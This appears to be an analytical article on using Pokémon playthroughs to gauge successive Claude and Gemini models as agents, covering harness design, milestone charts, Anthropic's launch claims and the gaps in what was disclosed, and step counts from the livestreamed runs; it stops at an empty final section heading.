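# Game milestones as informal measures of AI progress: what Pokémon playthroughs show about successive Claude and Gemini models

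## How a language model plays Pokémon, and what counts as a milestone

Pokémon Red and Blue are role-playing video games for Nintendo's Game Boy, dating from 1996. Since February 2025, Anthropic (which develops the Claude language models), Google (which develops Gemini) and many onlookers have treated a model's progress through these games as a sign of how good an agent it is. An agent here is a language model run in a loop, in which it observes, chooses an action, sees the result and continues towards a goal. Progress is usually measured by milestones, which are recognisable events in the game's story, such as winning a badge or getting out of a cave. The measure is informal because no common protocol settles which events count, how much help the model gets or how many attempts it may have. To interpret these claims, readers need to know how the game works and how the model is connected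 to it.

Anthropic's use of the game grew out of a side project by David Hershey, an employee who helps the company's customers build agents. He began working with Pokémon Red around June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He was partly inspired by Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 stream in which some 1.16 million people controlled the game together by typing button names. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, he explains that he wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks. He didn't program a route for Claude because that would only have tested whether it follows instructions, which he already knew. Hershey told The Information that the game was also "a much more visceral way of seeing general improvement on intelligence" than the usual tests. In the early days, employees shared the news in the company's internal chat when Claude left the hero's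 house and found the professor who starts the story. Hershey returned to the game with each major model release. He also acknowledged to Engadget that a small set of extra skills could let Claude finish the game, which would make it a much less interesting benchmark.

### The game

The player guides a hero through the fictional region of Kanto, catches creatures called Pokémon, trains a team of up to six and fights turn-based battles against wild Pokémon and other trainers. If the whole team faints, the hero wakes at the last Pokémon Center (a hospital) he visited, so a defeat delays the player but does not end the game. A run is one playthrough by one model from a new game. It lasts until the model finishes or someone stops or resets it.

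Eight towns each have a Gym, and the player earns a badge by beating its Gym Leader. With all eight badges, the player can go through Victory Road, a cave full of boulder puzzles, to reach the Indigo Plateau. There the player fights four strong trainers, the Elite Four, and then the Champion, the rival they have been fighting since the first day. Finishing the game normally means beating the Champion.

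| Badge, in the usual order | Gym Leader and town | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brock, Pewter City | Viridian Forest, a small maze |
| 2 | Misty, Cerulean City | Mt. Moon, a cave on several floors |
| 3 | Lt. Surge, Vermilion City | An errand for a character named Bill |
| 4 | Erika, Celadon City | Rock Tunnel, a dark cave |
| 5 | Koga, Fuchsia City | Long routes, some of them mazes |
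| 6 | Sabrina, Saffron City | Silph Co., an office tower full of teleporters |
| 7 | Blaine, Cinnabar Island | A sea crossing |
| 8 | Giovanni, Viridian City | A Gym that stays locked until the player has the other seven badges |

The early game has a fixed order. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network, not a language model, to play it. Their paper, *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, lists the steps: choose a first Pokémon, collect a parcel in Viridian City, carry it back to the professor, cross the forest, beat Brock, and cross Mt. Moon. In Cerulean City, the player can fight Misty before or after Bill's errand. Only the errand is needed to open the way to Vermilion City, so a player can arrive there with one badge or two. The player must still beat Misty eventually, because the League requires all eight badges. From Vermilion City on, the player can do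 many tasks in several orders, and some dungeons, such as the Seafoam Islands, are optional.

Milestones also differ in the skills they require. Crossing Mt. Moon is a matter of navigation, while the difficulty in Bill's errand is recognising what to do. The errand takes three simple interactions in a set order, and the sequence resets if the player leaves Bill's house. In the version of their experiment with sped-up text, Pleines and colleagues found that 71% of attempts reached the house but only 19% completed the errand. According to Engadget, one of Claude's more promising runs failed at the same point because the model did not recognise that it had to talk to Bill.

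Reports of this kind also cover two later games, FireRed and Crystal. FireRed is a 2004 remake of Red for the Game Boy Advance. It has sharper colour graphics but the same region and main story, so its milestones are almost the same as Red's. Crystal, a second-generation game, is set in a new region with eight badges and a League. After the League, the player can enter Kanto to earn eight more badges and face a last opponent, so a report that a model finished Crystal should specify which ending it reached.

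### One step of play

A language model takes in text and images and puts out text. Everything else it needs in order to play comes from the harness, the software around the model, which determines what the model sees, which tools it has, how its memory is kept and what its instructions say. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a blog analysis of the first public Claude livestream, describes a cycle of four stages:

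1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of tools, the model's own notes and the recent history, which includes the latest screenshot.
2. Claude writes out some reasoning and calls a tool, for instance one that presses a sequence of buttons. The harness carries out the presses in an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy, and returns a new screenshot with some facts about the state of the game.
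3. The harness checks whether the history has grown too long and, if so, has the model condense it.
4. The harness saves everything and begins again.

In one cycle that Engadget describes, Claude noted that a wild Zubat had interrupted its walk to square (24,24), decided to flee to save its resources, and pressed one button. The model receives no input between screenshots, so it does not see the character walking or being blocked by a tree.

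One such cycle is a step, which some writers call an action or a turn. How much happens in a step depends on the harness. For Pleines and colleagues, a step was one button press lasting 24 frames, well under a second. On the Claude stream, it could be a call to a navigation tool that walked the hero across the screen. The blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* reports that Claude Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, averaged 3.3 button presses per call when playing FireRed. A thousand steps in one harness may therefore cover far more of the game than a thousand in another.

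The history soon outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. For the Claude model in the first stream, the limit was 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). *The Blackout Strategy*, an essay on that stream, explains why simple fixes fail. If Claude kept its whole monologue, trivial detail would overwhelm its reasoning, but if it forgot each thought immediately, it could not carry out even a short plan.

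Harnesses therefore have the model summarize recent events after a set number of turns, then replace the detailed history with the summary. The Gemini harness did this every 100 turns, according to a description from Google's technical report reprinted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026). The FireRed replication did it every 20 turns because screenshots fill the context window quickly. The model usually also has notes, which it edits itself and which remain when the history is deleted.

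Much depends on what the model writes there. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two of the company's models after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files of notes, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 files sorted into directories, including a list of lessons from its own failures. Anthropic picked the example and gives no details of the two set-ups, so the comparison shows a difference in note-taking more clearly than it shows that the notes caused the progress.

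Bad notes can do lasting harm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once made all its Pokémon faint on purpose to escape from Mt. Moon. It reappeared at a nearby Pokémon Center, wrongly concluded that it had got through the cave, and deleted all its notes on the cave. In an early test for the FireRed replication, a small model wrote down that no direction of movement worked, then relied on that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns.

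### What the harness makes up for

Most of the remaining parts of the harness exist because the models of 2024 and 2025 read the Game Boy's screen badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mistook ordinary houses for the Pokémon Center and its own character for another one. One remedy is an overlay, which adds marks or text to the screenshot to show, for example, which squares the hero can walk on. Another is game-state text, which gives the model facts such as coordinates, money or the party's health that the harness reads from the emulator's memory. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model that played Pokémon Blue, describes one portion of the game in which the developer removed all images and the model played roughly as well without them, so that portion hardly tested its vision.

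The Gemini harness kept a text map to make up for the model's poor memory of places, with every square hidden until the model had seen it. Both the Claude and Gemini streams also used a pathfinder, which takes a destination and works out the moves, because models without one repeatedly try to walk through walls. The pathfinder was ordinary code on the Claude stream and a separately prompted copy of Gemini on the Gemini stream. Gemini also had a helper for the boulder puzzles of Victory Road.

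The last common part is a critic, a second instance of the model that checks the first. Gemini's critic read the same history every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations, or things the model had made up. Claude's critic checked the notes for contradictions and outdated entries after each summary. The weakness here is that an agent with a false belief may act on it for hours and will find it confirmed in its own notes.

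All this help makes it hard to tell how much of a result is due to the model and how much to the harness. Julian Bradshaw, who compared the two harnesses in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, warned that with too much scaffolding, one is hardly testing the model anymore, only the harness. Anthropic advises builders to keep trying to remove parts of a harness, because each part relies on an assumption about what the model cannot do, and these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

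That process ends with a vision-only harness, which shows the model screenshots but no game-state text, map or navigation aid. The model may still keep notes and summaries, because no model could get through a game this long without them. The blogger behind the FireRed replication examined nine open-source harnesses and found only one that showed the model nothing but screenshots, though others were advertised as doing so. In the replication, Fable 5 received an enlarged screenshot and its own notes each turn, and had one tool for pressing buttons and another for rewriting the notes.

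No harness can remove a model's memorised knowledge, which is what it learned about the game from its training text, including walkthroughs. Claude knew the Gym Leaders' names and order before it started. The replication's instructions told Fable 5 to distrust anything it remembered about Pokémon, but at turn 78, before its rival chose Charmander, it wrote that he was about to. Memorised knowledge does not always help, and Google's team thought Gemini hallucinated less in its second run, when its instructions told it to act like a complete newcomer. But some of any model's progress through such a famous game will come from memory of other people's playthroughs, and a milestone count cannot separate that part from the rest.

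### Reading a milestone chart

A milestone chart usually shows milestones on the vertical axis, roughly in story order, and steps or hours on the horizontal axis. Each model has one line, which usually represents a single run. The line rises when the model reaches a new milestone and stays flat in between, so a higher line means the model got further in the same number of steps or hours. Anthropic used this layout in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the post that made Hershey's project public.

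Long flat stretches mark the choke points, where a run spends a large share of its steps. *On Getting Unstuck*, an essay on Claude's eventual completion of Red, names Mt. Moon and Silph Co. as places where earlier versions struggled. *Claude Plays Pokemon* reports that Claude spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon during the second run on the stream. A line that ends on a flat stretch is ambiguous, because the model may have been unable to get any further, or the run may have been stopped when the model might soon have made progress.

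The milestone axis is a ranked list with no unit, so two neighbouring entries may be a few minutes or several days apart. Whoever draws the chart also decides how many entries to put in the early game, where weak models spend their time. Pleines and colleagues estimate that the stretch from the start to the end of Cerulean City, which includes two badges, is about 20% of the game. The order of events can also vary between runs. Google's two Gemini runs passed some events in different orders, and only the second went through the Seafoam Islands, so *Gemini 2.5* follows the order of the second run wherever they conflict. It also matters what counts as reaching a milestone. *ASH* (2026), which tests agents on the later game Pokémon Emerald, counts "Route 103" as reached when the player first sets foot there, but counts the battle with the rival only if the player wins.

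On the other axis, Anthropic counted the model's interactions with the game, while Google counted hours to allow for the different times that models take over each action. Counting interactions favours a harness that packs many presses into one, and counting hours favours a model that answers quickly. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts game frames instead, and its results for Pokémon Blue show differences that a count of milestones misses. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all won the first badge, but Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 and Grok 4.6 477,140, against a human record of about 40,435.

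## Anthropic's charts and launch claims

Anthropic published its Pokémon chart on 24 February 2025 to promote Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it returned to the game when it launched Claude 4 and Claude Fable 5. The fact that Anthropic sells these models is no reason to think its evidence is false, and its staff have been frank about how badly Claude plays. But Anthropic decided which game to report, which run to show and, with each new model, whether to report anything.

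### The February 2025 chart

The chart plots milestones in Pokémon Red (items obtained, areas reached and bosses beaten) against the number of interactions Claude completes. It compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with earlier versions of Sonnet. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house in Pallet Town where the story begins. Anthropic writes only that the versions in between got stuck very early, though Hershey told The Information that 3.5 Sonnet had given him "glimmers of hope". Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges. Anthropic mentions tens of thousands of interactions, and *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* reports roughly 35,000 actions to reach the area of the third Gym.

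Luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. The earlier models stall near the start while 3.7 Sonnet keeps progressing, and Anthropic used the chart to illustrate what it called "action scaling", a model's ability to keep calling tools and reacting to the results until an open-ended task is done. The same post has a chart for OSWorld, a test of operating a computer by mouse and keyboard, in which 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor start close together and draw apart as the number of steps grows. Hershey explained the Pokémon difference to Engadget by saying that 3.7 Sonnet could still stick with a wrong guess for hours, but the older models would never have dropped it.

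Dianne Na Penn, who leads research on Anthropic's product team, defended this kind of test to The Information, arguing that multiple-choice questions cannot measure how well a model pursues a goal over many actions, just as an SAT score does not measure how smart a person is. Hershey suspected that 3.7 Sonnet would not finish the game. He expected it to struggle in the Safari Zone, which the player must cross in a limited number of steps, because Claude had been poor at finding short routes in Mt. Moon.

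Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts each model had at Pokémon, so each line on the chart may show the only run, a typical run or the best of several. Under the OSWorld chart, it explains that the model had a single try at each problem. The number of attempts matters because the same model can get much further in one run than in another. One of 3.7 Sonnet's more promising public runs ended at Bill's errand, before the third badge, and a chart based on that run would have made the new model look clearly weaker.

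Anthropic also does not say whether every model had the same harness. It lists basic memory, the pixels of the screen, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around. Hershey later told Engadget about two more aids, the overlay and a way to read the game's memory, but did not say whether the charted runs had them. He also recalled spending "some ungodly number of hours tinkering" before an early Claude could leave the house and find the professor. If he kept improving the harness from one model to the next and did not rerun the old models, then 3.7 Sonnet had a better harness than 3.0 Sonnet, and those improvements account for part of the gap between them.

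Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the only model on the chart with extended thinking, a mode that lets a model reason at length before it acts. Anthropic credits the progress to extended thinking and agent training together. A run of 3.7 Sonnet with the mode off would have helped to separate their effects, but the post doesn't describe one. Extended thinking also makes the horizontal axis harder to interpret, because the chart counts all interactions equally even though one that follows long reasoning costs more than one that follows a sentence. Anthropic doesn't report the cost of any of the runs.

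The main launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, makes a broader claim than the chart. Below the benchmark table, Anthropic claims that the model "outperformed all previous models in our Pokémon gameplay tests". The chart covers only the Sonnet line, and Anthropic published no Pokémon result for Claude 3 Opus, the largest model of the previous generation. Anthropic refers readers to an appendix about the scaffolding for two coding and tool-use benchmarks on the same page, but not for Pokémon.

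### Claude 4 and the missing chart

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, three months after the chart. In *Claude 4*, Anthropic writes that Opus 4 "dramatically outperforms all previous models on memory capabilities" when developers let it keep files, and illustrates this with a "Navigation Guide" that Opus 4 wrote while playing Pokémon. A picture shows some of the notes, and the news item *Anthropic debuts new Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus models* quotes two pieces of advice from them: "If stuck, try OPPOSITE approach" and "Change Y-coordinate when horizontal movement fails."

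According to the caption, the notes help Opus 4 play better. Anthropic gives no badge count or comparison with 3.7 Sonnet to support this, so its focus had shifted from how far the model gets to how well it keeps records. Advice to try the opposite approach is sensible, but a model could write it in the first cave and still fail to get out.

9to5Mac reported that Opus 4 could play for 24 hours, compared with 45 minutes for the previous version, and that Claude, unlike Gemini, had not yet finished the game. The 45 minutes cannot be how long a harness could keep the older model playing, since 3.7 Sonnet had already spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon on the public stream. The two figures may measure how long each model kept to a plan. Without a definition, they don't show how far either model got, because a model can play for 24 hours without making progress.

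Julian Bradshaw, who compared the Claude and Gemini harnesses, wrote that Opus 4 had apparently got no further in Red than 3.7 Sonnet, with three badges, and that this was probably why Anthropic had not updated its chart. The badge count comes from Hershey, whom the WIRED reporter Kylie Robison had asked in person, but the explanation for the missing chart is Bradshaw's inference. It fits Anthropic's page, where Anthropic praises Opus 4's play without saying how far it got, but Anthropic gives no reason there for the missing chart.

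Anthropic may not have finished the very long runs that a chart like February's needs in time for the new models' launch. It may also have been unsure of the game's value as an internal benchmark, since Hershey had told Engadget that spring that he did not know how useful it would remain. But neither explanation accounts for why Anthropic still mentioned Pokémon and filled the space with notes, so Bradshaw's reading is more plausible.

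If he is right, the public record lacks evidence that progress stopped for a generation. Leaving out a flat result doesn't change the overall gain, from three badges in February 2025 to a finished game in 2026. But a reader who saw only Anthropic's published results could take the jump to 3.7 Sonnet as the normal gain from a new model, when the next model had gained nothing by the same measure. This kind of selective publication does most damage to the claim that each new model is a better agent than the last, because a flat result would contradict it.

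### Two models at 14,000 steps

Anthropic published the next numerical comparison outside a launch, in its April 2026 advice on harness design. After about 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town, while Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges. Anthropic also compared the two models' notes.

Comparing models at the same step count gives stronger evidence than comparing their final positions, because where a run ends depends partly on how long someone was willing to fund it. If one model plays for 10,000 steps and another for 100,000, the second may win more badges only because it had more turns. At the same step count, the difference is one of pace. A badge count alone can also hide a difference in pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took roughly 35,000 actions to get near its third badge, and Opus 4.6 had three badges at about 14,000 steps, so their final positions would look nearly the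 same. If an action in the first harness was worth about as much as a step in the second, which Anthropic does not establish, Opus 4.6 made the same progress in 40% of the turns or fewer.

The method only works if a step means the same thing for both models. For the Pokémon example, Anthropic does not state how many button presses a step could include, what help each model received, or whether both used the same harness. It does give this kind of assurance in the same article for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room it had for summaries of its own history, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% "with the same setup".

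It also compares a Sonnet with an Opus, which is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line. In the Claude 4 generation, an Opus token cost five times as much as a Sonnet token. Some of the gain may therefore come from using a bigger model, whereas the February chart compared models within one line. Anthropic also chose the 14,000-step cut-off after the runs. Progress in Pokémon comes in jumps, so a cut-off just after a model leaves a cave makes that model look better than one a few hundred steps earlier would. A full chart avoids this problem because readers can compare the models at any step count. The 14,000 figure is also approximate, since one of the Opus 4.6 notes on display is numbered step 14,557.

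None of this is likely to reverse the result, since three badges and the second town are far apart. The models' notes may help explain the difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote down what characters in the game had told it, including that Weedle has poison and Caterpie doesn't. Opus 4.6 instead recorded facts a player can act on, including that Bellsprout must be knocked out before it can use Sleep Powder, that the bag holds only 20 items, and that a certain basement wall is solid along its whole length. But a model that gets further also meets more things worth recording, so better notes may partly be a result of progress. Anthropic would have to run the same model with and without notes to find out how much they contribute, and it has published no such test for Pokémon.

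### FireRed from screenshots alone

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it claimed that the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed "with a minimal, vision-only harness". It said earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools. A time-lapse video showed the game from start to finish. According to the caption, the model had no maps, navigation aids or additional information about the state of the game.

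Opus 4.7 had already finished Red on the public stream with a fuller harness, so completing the game was no longer new. Unlike the earlier claims, this one was about scaffolding: Anthropic placed the result under "Vision" and used it to argue that Fable 5 needs less of it. If the description is accurate, the result also removes much of the doubt about the 2025 chart, since a model without an overlay, a pathfinder or game-state text cannot owe its success to them.

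A finished game is also a cleaner result than a badge count, because the run has a natural end and nobody could have stopped it at a flattering moment. One success proves that Fable 5 can finish the game, but not how reliably. Anthropic does not say how many attempts were made, so the result could be an impressive success on the only attempt or one finish in twenty by a model that usually fails. An outside replication under similar restrictions took Fable 5 as far as the first badge, which makes the claim more credible but does not test the long remainder of the game.

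The comparison with earlier models has the least support. Anthropic names none of them, does not describe their tools, and gives no milestone at which any of them stopped. Its 2025 results also came from a different game, Red, and an older model might see better in FireRed too, because the graphics are sharper. A fair test would run Opus 4.8, the model just before Fable 5, in the same minimal harness for the same number of steps. If Anthropic ran that test, it has not published the result. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* points out that even on the public stream, the harness changed so much between versions that nobody knows how the older models would do with the current one.

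Anthropic gave such details for other tests on the same day. A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, covers Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. The table compares what Anthropic disclosed about that benchmark with what it disclosed about FireRed.

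| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Pokémon FireRed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Five at each of 89 tasks, 445 in all | Not stated |
| Harness | mini-SWE-agent, with the reason for switching to it | "Minimal, vision-only"; no code |
| Effort setting | High | Not stated |
| Result of Fable 5 | 84.3% | Finished the game |
| Result of an earlier Claude | Opus 4.8: 82.7% | "Struggled" |
| Turns handed to another model | Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of attempts | Not stated |

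The launch page also omits how many steps, tokens and hours the FireRed run took and how much it cost. It doesn't include what notes the model could keep, what its instructions said about Pokémon, whether the game paused while the model was thinking, or whether a person ever intervened. Each of these details could change what the result means. For example, a person who restarted the run after a bad save would have removed the kind of obstacle that ended some earlier runs.

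These details also let other people find mistakes. Harbor, which maintains the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same harness and got 81%, while Anthropic got 83% with the same configuration. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected the effort level it had reported as Fable 5's best on another test. Outsiders can't correct the FireRed claim in this way because it doesn't state any settings.

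Anthropic notes that the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after it had collected almost all of the model's training data, so the model could not have studied the answers. Players had published walkthroughs of FireRed long before, but Anthropic does not discuss how much of them Fable 5 remembered.

### The Slay the Spire ratios

Anthropic also reported a result for a second game, Slay the Spire, on the Fable 5 page, in a form better suited to measurement. In this card game, the player builds a deck while climbing through several acts. A defeat ends the attempt, and the next one starts from the beginning with different encounters. Attempts are short compared with a Pokémon run, so a tester can run many of them and report how often the model succeeds.

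Anthropic claims that access to persistent files improved Fable 5's performance three times more than it improved that of Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 reached the game's final act three times more often. The first claim implies that Anthropic tested the same model with and without its notes, which can show how much the notes contribute. The Pokémon examples lack such a test, and comparing two different models at 14,000 steps can't isolate the effect of the notes.

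But Anthropic published only the ratios. The first claim would be true if the files raised Opus 4.8's score by one point and Fable 5's by three, or if they raised the scores by 10 and 30. The second claim also omits how many times each model tried and how many times it reached the final act. If each model had ten attempts, Fable 5 might have succeeded three times and Opus 4.8 once. If the models were equally good, chance would give Fable 5 at least three of those four successes about 29% of the time. With a hundred attempts each, and thirty successes against ten, chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in a thousand tests. The launch page's claim is consistent with both cases, but only the second would be good evidence that Fable 5 is the better player.

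### After Fable 5

The system card's table of contents lists neither game. The card's capabilities chapter covers subjects from coding and mathematics to healthcare and the life sciences, and its headline scores are normally averages over five attempts per task. Anthropic thus kept Pokémon for the announcement, where a time-lapse can impress a general reader, and based its formal account of the model's abilities on other evidence.

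Games also disappear from the announcements of later models. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the new model with Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 on fourteen benchmarks, from protein design to robotics, but none is a video game. Anthropic now illustrates long tasks with engineering work that lasts for days and the coordination of more than a thousand subagents, copies of a model that each do part of a job.

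This silence is weaker evidence of a disappointing result than the silence in May 2025. When Opus 4 came out, Claude still had five badges to earn and the Pokémon League to beat, so a better model could have gotten further. Once Fable 5 had finished FireRed from screenshots, a successor could match that result but not get further. Anthropic could still report how many attempts in ten succeed or how many steps a finish takes. Either figure could show whether Fable 5.2 plays better than Fable 5, but a second time-lapse could not.

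## Livestreamed Claude runs from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7

In February 2025, Hershey began streaming Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red on Twitch, a live video site. Anthropic could choose which run to show the public in a chart or time-lapse, but it gave up most of that control by streaming. Viewers could read the model's reasoning beside the game and watch it fail for weeks at a time, and some counted its steps.

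The stream is still observational evidence rather than a controlled trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had three runs, but later models seem to have had one each, and the harness changed along the way. Hershey also reset the game when he switched to a new model, so some runs ended because a new model was released, while Claude was stuck but still playing. The record also has gaps. Manifold's *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), a page where people bet play money on the Opus 4 run, reports that the stream went down for several days while Claude finished Rock Tunnel and reached Celadon City. The page's creator settled some bets by inference (Claude was in Celadon, so it must have passed through Lavender Town) and others from Hershey's logs.

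### What each version reached

The step counts below come from those logs, from viewers' notes and from the counter on the stream, which goes up as Claude thinks, according to Manifold's *What milestones will the (on-screen) Step Count reach in ClaudePlaysPokemon?*

| Model | Furthest point in Red | Steps | Known harness changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025 | Three badges | Third badge at about 61,000 in its second run | Starting point: overlay, navigation tool, facts from the game's memory, critic |
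| Opus 4, May to August 2025 | Three badges, Celadon City | Rock Tunnel by 38,000, Lavender Town by 52,279 | Some, which Hershey listed in a public document |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | No fourth badge | Fewer than 3.7 Sonnet to the same point | None reported |
| Opus 4.5, from late 2025 | Eight badges, Victory Road | 230,000, still stuck there | Support for the move Surf, safer handling of spin and teleport tiles, side entrances to gates, fewer tailored prompts |
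| Opus 4.6, from February 2026 | Eight badges, Victory Road | About 30,000 to get there, then months inside | None reported |
| Opus 4.7 | Finished the game, May 2026 | About 112,000 by one doubtful count | Added: zoom tool, stored screenshots, longer button sequences. Gone by then: critic, visual hints, some general advice, limits on memory files |

Sources disagree about whether Claude made progress on Pokémon Red in mid-2025. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a December 2025 post by a regular viewer, says Claude made "no real progress" between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. According to the post, the versions in between reached the usual sticking points faster but never got past Erika's Gym or the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze beneath Celadon City. However, bettors on Manifold recorded that Opus 4 had gone further than any earlier run when it entered Rock Tunnel.

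The two accounts are consistent if progress is measured in badges, since 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 both finished with three. But Opus 4 had its three badges before step 50,000, while 3.7 Sonnet needed about 61,000 steps in its second run. Opus 4 then crossed a dark cave and reached two more towns, so "no real progress" is too harsh. The result that Anthropic apparently left out of its launch material was flat only in badge count, which doesn't register progress made between beating Lt. Surge and beating Erika.

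### Opus 4.5 and its choke points

Opus 4.5 got past both obstacles in late 2025. The early game had also become easy for it. In its second run, 3.7 Sonnet had reached Pewter City by step 5,500 and left Mt. Moon at step 21,496, so it took about 16,000 steps to get through the first Gym and the cave. Opus 4.5 spent about 1,000 steps in Mt. Moon.

Celadon City was harder, because a tree blocks the way to Erika's Gym and the player has to remove it with the move Cut. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that Claude circled the top of the gym for about four days, or 8,000 steps, and tried to cut through the roof. It then gave up and went to the Hideout, where arrows on the floor send the player spinning across the room. The only way forward began with two arrows to Claude's left, but Claude knew its goal was to the right. It visited that spot dozens of times and seemed to notice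 the arrows on fewer than five of those visits, which took about 9,000 steps. When it finally returned to the gym, more than 13,000 steps after leaving, it found the tree almost at once.

Claude had help in the Hideout that earlier models lacked. Joshua Levine, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, quotes from Hershey's list of harness changes for Opus 4.5. The navigation tool now treated spin and teleport tiles as closed, because the model could not tell when a planned route had crossed one. The harness also waited for the hero to stop spinning before it took the next screenshot. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* describes these changes as making the Hideout easier but not trivial. Nobody tested an older model in the new harness, so it is unknown how much of the breakthrough there came from Opus 4.5 itself. Erika's Gym is clearer evidence of a better model, since none of the reported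 changes concerned the tree.

The rest of the run consists mostly of two buildings:

| Stretch of the Opus 4.5 run | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the game to Silph Co. | 29,000 | 13% |
| Silph Co. | 50,000 | 22% |
| Safari Zone | 8,000 | 3% |
| Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 | 49% |
| Everything else, including Victory Road so far | 31,000 | 13% |

*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* reports a total of 230,000 steps for a date when Claude was already stuck in Victory Road. The last row is that total minus the steps in the earlier rows.

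To get through Silph Co., the player needs a Card Key, which lies on the floor in a remote part of the tower. For unclear reasons, Opus 4.5 treated items on the floor as worthless. It often failed to detect them, although the harness put a small text label on each, and when it did detect the key, it tended to dismiss it as an irrelevant character. It searched the floors repeatedly for weeks before it picked up the key, on a trip much like the others and for no reason that viewers could see.

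The Safari Zone, which Hershey had expected to stop 3.7 Sonnet, took Opus 4.5 only 8,000 steps of fairly disciplined searching. Its one major mistake there was walking past the Gold Teeth, an item the player trades for Strength, the move needed to push the boulders in Victory Road. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* points out that this kind of dependency would have stopped many earlier models altogether. Opus 4.5 noticed what it had missed after finishing the mansion and used its notes to return quickly to the right place.

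Claude struggled most in Cinnabar Mansion, where the player presses switches to open and close barriers. It could not work out which press had moved which barrier, and it wrote its wrong conclusions into its notes and then acted on them. Claude needed 112,000 steps to get a single key. In the first part of the run, it had made 48,854 steps in a little over 300 hours. At that pace, 112,000 steps would take at least four weeks of continuous play.

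*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* concludes that "persistence does wonders". Viewers kept declaring the run dead and asking Hershey to step in, but each time Claude eventually stumbled on the answer. A human that bad at the game would have quit. The observation is fair, but it makes milestones harder to interpret. Given enough steps, an agent that never tires will get past an obstacle by chance and reach the same milestone as an agent that understood the puzzle.

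### The same milestone at a different pace

Opus 4.6 took over in February 2026, about two weeks after Opus 4.5 had entered Victory Road. It reached Victory Road in roughly 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. It solved the first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach. But each later puzzle had more squares to try, and Claude began to doubt that there was a switch.

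Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 got nearly equally far, since both won eight badges and neither left Victory Road. But Opus 4.5 took 6.6 to 7.7 times as many steps to reach Victory Road. The ratio is a range because the step count for Opus 4.5 is only partly known. The four stretches with a known count add up to at least 199,000 steps, and it was already inside Victory Road at 230,000.

That ratio leans heavily on one building. Without Cinnabar Mansion, Opus 4.5 needed between 87,000 and 118,000 steps. The mansion has to come out of the other run as well, and here the evidence is thinner. Viewers tracked the steps of Opus 4.6 on Reddit, but the written accounts of its run give no separate figure for the mansion, so the adjusted ratio depends on an assumption:

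| Steps Opus 4.6 is assumed to have spent in the mansion | Ratio without the mansion |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.9 to 3.9 |
| 5,000 | 3.5 to 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 4.4 to 5.9 |
| 15,000 | 5.8 to 7.9 |

Removing the mansion from the comparison changes little if Opus 4.6 spent about half of its steps there, as Opus 4.5 did. If Opus 4.6 got through it quickly, more than half of its apparent advantage came from one set of switches. Silph Co. matters nearly as much. Removing both buildings from the Opus 4.5 run and nothing from the Opus 4.6 run lowers the ratio to between 1.2 and 2.3.

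The two long stalls still matter, because getting stuck less is part of being a better agent. But each model went through each building only once. Suppose that Claude had the same small chance of picking up the Card Key on every trip past it. The time it needed would then vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation about as large as the average. If two equally good models were observed once each, a given one would be at least six times faster than the other about one time in seven. Luck could therefore explain a fast passage through one building, but it is a poor explanation of the whole Opus 4.6 run, which had to avoid a stall like Opus 4.5's in the Hideout, Silph Co. and the mansion. Opus 4.6 was very probably the faster player, but the factor of six or seven comes from one run of each model and is not a reliable measure of the difference between them.

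Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 tied in Victory Road, but Opus 4.5 had about two weeks there before the reset, while Opus 4.6 had months. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* predicted that Opus 4.5 would finish the game with unlimited time. That is plausible given how it got through the mansion, but the reset left the prediction untested.

### How Opus 4.7 got through Victory Road

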